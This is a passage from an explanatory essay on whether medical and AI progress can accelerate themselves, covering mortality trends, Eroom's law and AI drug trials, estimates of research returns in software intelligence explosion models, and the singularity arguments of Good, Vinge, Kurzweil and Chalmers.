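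*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance of dying within particular age ranges in 450 regions of Western Europe. The table compares both sets of figures with the threshold in the earlier model population, where the risk of death doubles every eight years of age.

| Measure | Needed for escape velocity | Actual pace for men | Actual pace for women |
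|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life expectancy at 65, mid-1990s to 2012 | 8.6 months a year | 1.9 months | 1.7 months |
| Remaining life expectancy at 65, since 2012 | 8.6 months a year | 1.1 months | 1.0 month |
| Chance of dying between 55 and 74, 2010s | falls 8.3% a year | falls 1.2% | falls 0.7% |
| Chance of dying between 75 and 84, 2010s | falls 8.3% a year | falls 1.4% | falls 1.4% |

Progress against death in old age would therefore have to be roughly six to twelve times as fast. In the model, a 1.4% annual fall in death rates adds about one month a year to an 80-year-old's life expectancy, but 5.8 months are needed. The same fall does slow the rise in a person's risk of dying, which then doubles every nine and a half years instead of every eight.

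Official planners expect nothing close to the threshold. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* projects that US death rates, adjusted for age and sex, will fall by 0.73% a year over the long run. In its fastest scenario, they fall by 1.24% a year.

Death rates also depend on much besides medicine. *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* (Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson, 2026) found that early deaths linked to drugs, alcohol and other neuropsychiatric conditions rose in the United States and Canada. Preventing those deaths would raise life expectancy without bringing a treatment for ageing any closer.

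The leading regions may therefore be a better guide to what medicine can achieve. Bonnet and colleagues found that life expectancy at birth in these regions kept rising by about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women, while gains in the regions with the lowest life expectancy fell by more than half. They conclude that human longevity hasn't yet reached its limit.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the steady pace depends partly on which regions count as leading each year. Those that led in the 1990s have since slowed. Western inner London rose from 132nd to first for men between 2005 and 2019, perhaps partly because healthier, richer people moved there. The leading regions are also improving too slowly, since even a gain of 2.5 months a year in life expectancy at birth is far below the threshold of nearly a year for the young.

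De Grey accepts the slowdown but rejects the conclusion Olshansky and colleagues drew from it. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, he says their data show that lives will lengthen by more than another decade only if medicine makes fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. He objects that their title calls such lengthening implausible, because he sees no basis for ruling out those breakthroughs. Olshansky and colleagues themselves say the limits "are not brick walls". The trend reflects what medicine achieves by treating one disease after another, so it can't settle whether repairing the damage of ageing would work. It does show that no such breakthrough has yet affected national death rates.

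### Whether medical progress feeds itself

Medicine could speed itself up most directly by keeping researchers alive and working. Suppose a scientist's career lasts 40 years and laboratories recruit at a constant rate. If a new treatment meant that nobody ever had to retire, the number of researchers would grow each year by one-fortieth of its original size, which is 2.5% in the first year and a smaller percentage later. If drug research productivity falls by about 3.5% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, even this growth would not keep the number of new drugs each year steady.

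Actual gains are far smaller, with remaining life expectancy at 65 rising by less than a year in the past decade. If scientists spent all of that extra time in the laboratory, their careers would be about 2% longer. Research effort would have had to rise by about 40% to offset a decade of falling productivity, so longer lives speed up research only very slightly.

Money is a stronger link, because companies spend some of the revenue from successful drugs looking for new ones. But this produces acceleration only if each round of revenue buys more progress than the last, and for most of the industry's history it has bought less.

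### Eroom's law

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) counted the new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number halved about every nine years from 1950 and fell about 80-fold in total. The paper called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline is steeper than the one Bloom and colleagues measured, partly because they divided spending by wages, which rose faster than other prices.

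At that rate, drug companies must increase their research spending by 8% a year just to keep approvals constant. In an economy growing by 2.5% a year, drug research would double its share of the economy every 13 years. Revenue can support such growth only for a while, so the financial loop can't sustain itself indefinitely.

Scannell and colleagues propose four main causes. The first is that old drugs remain available. A new drug for high cholesterol has to improve on treatments that are already effective and cheap. They compare this to a musician having to outsell the Beatles while every Beatles record is free. Past success therefore makes the next success harder, which is the opposite of the feedback that runaway progress requires.

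They also blame regulators, who tend to tighten safety rules after each scandal and seldom relax them, and companies that respond to competition by adding staff and money. Finally, they argue that companies came to rely too heavily on brute force, testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein. This is fast, but a molecule that binds to the protein may still do nothing for the patient.

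DNA sequencing shows that a rapidly improving tool can do little to speed up a slow process. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the early 2020s, so the price halved roughly every 15 months. Yet the cost of developing a new drug kept rising for the first decade of that period. Sequencing helps researchers find possible causes of disease, but it doesn't shorten clinical trials. Much of the improvement in sequencing also came from fields outside medicine, including optics, chemistry and computing.

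The decline has since stopped, at least on this measure. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that approvals per dollar began to rise after about 2010. The paper attributes the rise partly to better genetic information about which proteins matter in a disease, so cheap sequencing may have helped after a delay. Companies also turned to rare diseases and other conditions with few existing treatments, where a new drug has less competition.

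A rise in drug approvals per dollar is good news for the patients concerned, but it is poor evidence that medicine is approaching escape velocity. A count of approvals gives a drug for a rare childhood disease the same weight as one for heart failure, and remaining life expectancy at 65 grew more slowly during the recovery in approvals per dollar than before it.

### What AI could speed up

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He suggested that people might then live to 150, noting that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the doubling came from fewer children dying, while a second doubling would have to come from older people living longer. According to the OECD's *Life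 expectancy and healthy life expectancy at older ages*, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose by only six years between 1970 and 2023.

His tenfold speed-up would still be enough if it applied to all of medicine. Ten times the present gain at 65 is about ten months a year, more than the 8.6 months required. The acceleration would come from computing, so medicine wouldn't have to improve itself.

The measured effect of AI on drug development is mixed so far. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% to 90% of these drugs passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the historical average. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. Only ten drugs had completed phase II, so the second figure is very uncertain. These results fit the idea that AI has become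 good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but not yet at identifying which biological process to change.

One later trial is more encouraging. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger and longer trial is needed to confirm the result.

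AI may shorten the search for a drug more than the testing. If testing takes eight years, patients would still wait eight years for a drug that was discovered instantly. But medicine could improve faster even with that delay. With enough volunteers and money, companies could test ten times as many drugs at once, and after eight years ten times as many would reach patients each year.

Delay matters much more when each treatment depends on the results of the last. This is true of de Grey's later therapies, because doctors have to see what damage remains after the first ones. Eight years of testing then adds eight years to every round, however quickly a machine designs the next drug.

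### Trials as long as ageing

Some treatments for ageing need trials that last as long as ageing does, but others can be tested in less time. People who doubt that progress will be rapid often say that all of them need such long trials.

Suppose a drug halves the speed at which people age, and researchers give it to 10,000 people aged 60 while another 10,000 take a placebo. In the model population, about 610 people in the placebo group die within five years, compared with about 540 in the treated group. Chance could produce a gap nearly that large, so a drug with an enormous long-term benefit would look barely useful. After 15 years, the figures are about 2,650 and 1,900, a gap too large to be due to chance. Testing the drug on 80-year-olds would give a clear answer sooner, because more of them die each year.

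A treatment that made 60-year-olds biologically 40 would be far easier to detect. In the first year, about 100 people would die in the placebo group and about 18 in the treated group. The objection therefore applies mainly to drugs that slow ageing. Finding out how long the benefit lasts would be the slow part of testing rejuvenation.

Trials that wait for deaths or serious illness already take years. FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* cites the SELECT trial of semaglutide, a drug for obesity and diabetes. The trial took about 3.3 years to show fewer deaths and heart attacks among overweight people with heart disease.

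Researchers hope to save time by using surrogate measures in place of survival. The best-known are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA. In one result that FoundMyFitness lists, 16 weeks of vitamin D turned such a clock back by 1.85 years in overweight and obese African Americans. If that meant 1.85 more years of life, four months of vitamin D would add as much life as all of medicine now adds for 65-year-olds in about two decades.

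The clock is much more likely to have responded to something other than the speed of ageing. To trust a clock, researchers would have to show that treatments which turn it back also make people live longer. That would take at least some long trials, although a proven clock could shorten all the later ones.

Researchers can test treatments for ageing faster in mice than in people. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) combined two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, and raised the median lifespan of female mice by about 35% and of males by about 27%, more than either drug did alone. This supports the idea that the effects of such treatments can add up. But as with severe dieting, people might gain a much smaller percentage than mice.

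Human tests of rejuvenation have barely started. One method, partial cellular reprogramming, briefly switches on genes that return a cell to a younger pattern of activity, aiming to stop before the cell loses its identity or becomes cancerous. In January 2026, US regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial, in people with optic nerve damage. The trial mainly tests safety in a single organ, so even complete success would not show whether the method can rejuvenate a heart or a brain.

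### Forecasts of escape velocity

Forecasters who named a ceiling for life expectancy were usually proved wrong within a few years, while those who extended the old trend have recently been too optimistic. Olshansky did better than most when he predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. Life expectancy for Japanese women is above that, but his figure also included men, who die younger.

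Forecasts of escape velocity are harder to check because most of their dates lie in the future.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date of escape velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2018 | 2028 to 2030 |
| Aubrey de Grey | 2021 | 50% chance by 2036 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2024 | 2029 to 2035 |
| George Church, a geneticist | 2025 | would not be surprised by 2050 |

Between his two forecasts, Kurzweil moved the earliest date back by one year and the latest by five. The earliest dates now look almost impossible, because a treatment that will transform death rates by 2029 should already be in large human trials, and reprogramming has only just reached its first small trial.

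De Grey's date leaves more time but still requires a very large change. The yearly gain at 65 would have to grow by about 24% a year for ten years to rise from one month to 8.6 months by 2036. Since 2012, the yearly gain has been little more than half what it was before. A sudden breakthrough could make that comparison irrelevant, and de Grey's forecast depends on one.

Expert opinion has also shifted without much evidence from humans to explain it. In 2004, de Grey complained that leading biologists, including David Sinclair, expected medicine to lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. By 2023, Sinclair believed that the first person to live to 150 had already been born.

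The biologist Steven Austad has bet Olshansky that someone alive by 2000 will live to 150. Both men agreed that Austad can win only if researchers make a breakthrough against ageing itself, probably by the middle of this century. A person born in 2000 would turn 150 in 2150.

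## Whether computing can sustain its own acceleration

Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, yet the growth of computing has stayed close to exponential. Even that pace required a growing workforce, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, because people still did most of the research.

Returns to research in computing have been high enough that they were not the obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite estimates that r, a measure of these returns, has historically been about 7 for computing hardware, and was about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high. Both figures also compare progress with research spending, which buys equipment as well as labour. Chan and colleagues point out that r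 is lower when only labour increases, as happens when AI researchers are added.

### If AI systems do the research

The leading AI companies aim to automate their own research. An improved AI system can start helping to develop its successor almost immediately, whereas a better chip design is of no use until a factory makes the chips. If this feedback made progress accelerate while the stock of computers stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

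The automated workforce could be very large. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The true equivalent could be ten times higher or lower than 20 million.

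This calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computation to run than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the system needed less computation to run.

A larger workforce makes research faster at the start, but whether it then speeds up or slows down depends on r. Suppose AI systems have just taken over all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in 300 days. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency in the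 equation becomes infinite in less than three months.

### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r for software much as they do for chips, by comparing growth in the technology with growth in research effort. They usually measure the technology level as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Both of Forethought's studies of this question start from work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) at Epoch AI. In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI compared this rate with the number of researchers in the field.

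The table shows those estimates, as reported by Forethought, and later ones by Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The ranges are 90% intervals, except the one for chess, which is a 95% interval.

| Kind of software | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | – |
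| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | – |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | – |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. That row is also the most relevant, because language models are the most likely basis for automated researchers.

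Counting researchers is an unreliable way to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill count everyone who has published a paper in a field. Chan and colleagues explain that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people elsewhere who contributed, while a broad one includes people who did not. If the number of authors doubled while true effort quadrupled, the estimate of r would be about twice as high as it should be.

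A more serious problem is that researchers also gained far more computing power for experiments during the years these estimates cover, and some of the progress probably depended on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and small ones when it uses little. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers might never have found such improvements or had any use for them. Estimates of r from those years therefore probably overstate what extra labour could achieve alone.

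But the estimates also miss some progress, because they mostly measure the efficiency of a system's initial training. They leave out gains from later fine-tuning and better tools, as well as abilities that earlier systems lacked. Forethought suggests that fine-tuning and tools could as much as double r, and that new abilities could plausibly double it again. Its best guess for r is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of computers. Both adjustments are mostly judgement, and the final range includes both slowdown and runaway growth.

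An r modestly above 1 could still matter within a few years. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

However, a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, even though researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold rise takes about 23 months. Both figures start from today's pace and exclude any immediate jump when machines take over.

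### What the simulations add

Forethought's follow-up study, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes that jump. It defines full automation as the point where 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, can replace each human researcher. That is 900 times as much labour, but the computing power for experiments stays the same, so research speeds up by much less than 900-fold. In a separate survey that used the same definition, five AI researchers estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress between twofold and twentyfold.

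The simulations draw three main quantities at random from wide ranges. The first is the initial speed-up in software progress, which ranges from a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is the initial returns to research, r, which range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the ceiling on software, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling. The results show how much AI progress would happen in a short time, measured against the recent pace.

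| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These chances depend heavily on the initial jump. The study attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of AI progress. The median jump is therefore enough for the first row, even without further acceleration.

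In the median case, r also falls below 1 early, after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, because it declines by the same amount with each doubling, from 1.2 to zero. Software therefore makes most of its gains while progress is slowing down. In a separate estimate, Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that progress would at first keep accelerating after the jump at about 60%.

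The simulations set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 1, which favours acceleration because a shortage of experiments then slows research but never stops it. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates was close to zero, and an elasticity that low would end the acceleration quickly. The simulations also assume that companies never get any more computers, which works against acceleration, since real companies would almost certainly keep buying them. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers.

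### Efficiency and capability

All these estimates treat a better AI system as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

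Research tasks in the model are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. Each doubling of the technology level A multiplies efficiency by 2^η and the share of tasks left to people by 2^(−μ). This gives two returns, one for each kind of progress:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Growth is singular if both are above 1. If either is 1 or lower, progress eventually settles at a steady rate or slows down, however high the other is.

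Suppose that σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks at almost no cost. People can then put ten times as much effort into each remaining task, and only a tenth of the tasks still limit output. Research output can reach at most 100 times what the same people would produce alone, and that limit rises only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

Suppose instead that AI learns to do nearly every task but never becomes cheaper to run. A fixed stock of computers then supplies a fixed amount of labour, spread over more tasks. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows just as it does with a fixed number of human researchers.

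In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, yet growth can still become infinite in finite time. Aghion and colleagues assumed that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Tadepalli instead assumes that they take over a constant fraction each time A doubles, so automation speeds up as the doublings come faster.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent history. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year in continuous terms) by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies (0.86 a year), which gives 1.07.

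The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are about 3.5.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times.

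| Returns | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws is more robust. Its growth rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while all the other inputs together account for 24%.

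That growth rate is hard to establish. The baseline combines four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. It implies efficiency returns of about 0.1, while the highest implies about 1.4.

The efficiency returns also depend on how research effort is measured. If the measure includes computing power for experiments, effort has grown by about 1.15 a year, and the returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli leaves this computing power out of the model and acknowledges that it could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. The model is therefore more useful for showing how AI labour could fail to produce an explosion than for showing that it would produce one.

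The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. The 60% figure comes from METR's tasks with measured human times of more than four hours, and there are only 15 of them. If Tadepalli also includes tasks of one to four hours, the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They follow one trip round the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output for a 1% change in its input. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three:

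returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. The first term already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests of AI systems. They treat the score as the logarithm of capability, so each additional point means the same proportional gain.

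| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year |
| Effect of capability on research effort | unknown | Almost no direct evidence |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 | Scores of systems trained with different amounts of computing power |

A value of 6.5 means that 1% better algorithms add about 0.065 points to the score, and a doubling adds 4.5. The unknown term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that AI systems scoring one point higher must raise research productivity by about 15%. This is because gaining a point takes about 15% better algorithms and, with returns to research of 1, making another gain of that size in the same time takes 15% more effort.

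For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from around that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or roughly 9% per point.

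The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. For the product to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points instead of fourfold.

### How secure the 9% and the 15% are

The fourfold gain comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research effort, because experiments need computing power. Both corrections move the estimate further below the threshold.

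However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%, slightly more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising. By their comparison, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the threshold for four of them, assuming research effort still triples every year.

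| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it may still have been small when most of the progress in the table occurred.

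The 6.5 figure also assumes that better algorithms are equivalent to more computing power. It comes from comparing systems trained with different amounts of computing power. If some algorithms help only in very large training runs, as the transformer's history suggests, a company with a fixed stock of computers would gain less from them.

Spending offers another way to estimate the unknown term. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much research effort would grow with more of that input. For example, if half the budget goes on running AI systems, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by about 0.5%. Using a 2023 study, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the index is worth 15% to 30% more AI labour. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI systems to reach the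 threshold, while at 15%, even the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, and the 2023 study is out of date, but the calculation shows how far research may have to shift towards AI labour.

### Temporary spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold may soon fall back below it, because AI may improve only some of the algorithms used in training. The others then become a bottleneck, and even the improved ones may have little room to get better. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

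In a July 2026 experiment by METR, AI agents and people tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that simply running more AI agents as researchers adds little at present. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

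Acceleration might also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as optimising algorithms. AI research would then accelerate while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Skills learned on checkable tasks might later carry over to others, but nobody knows how well.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies publish figures that suggest their research is changing quickly, though outsiders cannot check most of them. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since AI can produce many of them with little effort.

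Anthropic's most relevant figure is an index of the share of its research that AI does with only high-level human supervision. The company divided its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic says its own models rated how far AI had automated each task. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI-led share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders cannot examine the tasks behind them.

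In Tadepalli's model, if AI did 26% of the work at no cost and people moved to the remaining tasks, research output would rise at most 1.35-fold if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and about 2.2-fold if σ is 0.61. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead. Still, these figures make a fourfold increase in research output look doubtful.

The speed of the change is more informative than the level. Work led by people fell from 99% to 74% of the total in five months. If 46% of that fall came from software progress, as Tadepalli assumes for time horizons, and the other inputs stay the same, the capability returns are just under 1, far below the baseline of 3.45. This suggests that capability, as well as efficiency, could be a bottleneck. However, two data points from a company's own index cannot overturn an estimate based on years of data,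 and Anthropic's test of automation may be stricter than succeeding at a task half the time.

In April 2026, an Anthropic model chose better next steps than human researchers 64% of the time in the company's own comparison, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. In a September 2026 post, the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

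Independent evidence is scarce and mostly older. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 programming issues, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers were slower with AI. The AI systems of 2026 are much more capable, so this result is weak evidence of their current effect, but it shows why reported gains need to be checked by experiment.

None of these figures directly measures how much more research gets done when an AI system improves by one point, which Cunningham and colleagues need to know. They propose measuring this with a randomised trial. A company could, for example, give some of its research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how much computing power they use to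 train new models. With those figures, outsiders could calculate the strength of the loop and see whether it was approaching 1.

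## How the technological singularity argument compares

The argument for a technological singularity is older than any measurement of AI research, and it goes further than most models of computing. Those models are mostly about whether better software can supply more researchers of the same ability. The singularity argument is that machines will design machines more intelligent than themselves until machines far exceed human ability.

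### Three claims with one name

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this argument but draws a conclusion about forecasting. He wrote that once minds greater than ours direct events, "our models must be discarded". He had noticed the problem among science-fiction writers, who used to set their galactic empires millions of years in the future and now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable much sooner. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

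Vinge expected a runaway in which each new intelligence creates a greater one in less time, but his point about the limits of forecasting doesn't depend on that feedback. If engineers built one machine far more intelligent than any person, people couldn't foresee what it would invent, even if the machine never managed to design a better one.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from historical trends. He estimates that the pace of technological progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Doubling every decade gives only about 14,800 years. The rest would have to come from the acceleration itself speeding up, which he also claims.

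In Kurzweil's account, each technology levels off, but another takes over. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He attributes the trend to positive feedback, in which each stage of progress supplies the methods for the next, but his forecast requires only that the trend continue, whatever its cause. He says growth rates stay finite, as they do under the double exponential he favours.

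Kurzweil also disagrees with Vinge about prediction. He thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity and will understand more as they merge with their machines. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* therefore lists the "prediction horizon" as a separate meaning of "singularity".

Only Good's claim depends on a feedback condition, so evidence for either of the other two does little to support it. A century of steadily cheaper computing fits Kurzweil's trend, but people designed nearly all of those computers. Vinge recognised the difference, predicting that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

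### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument in 2010. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
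2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Each premise allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, which stop intelligent systems from using abilities they have. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision not to build the next machine.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman found a weakness in the second argument. Intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and we would still find that it had evolved on our planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody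 to notice. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers was inclined to rely mainly on the brain simulation argument.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. But engineers can improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer. Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that can be improved in this way, or to lead to one soon afterwards. One modest improvement is enough to turn AI into AI+, so this premise doesn't depend on feedback either.

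The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

### What "unquestionably" leaves out

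Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument shows at most that each machine can design a better one, and intelligence could keep rising forever without ever rising much in total. The table starts from human level and gives the first machine a gain of 10%. Chalmers suggests, as an example, that 100 times human intelligence might count as superintelligence.

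| Size of each gain compared with the last | First three gains | Where the sequence leads |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth larger | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | Past 100 times human level at the 20th machine |
| Equal | 10%, 10%, 10% | Past 100 times human level at the 49th machine |
| One-tenth smaller | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | Never above 2.7 times human level |
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | Never above 1.22 times human level |

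Every machine in the table is better than its designer, so Good's premise holds in all four rows, but only the first two produce an explosion. The other two don't satisfy the proportionality thesis, and even a small shortfall from it prevents an explosion if it persists.

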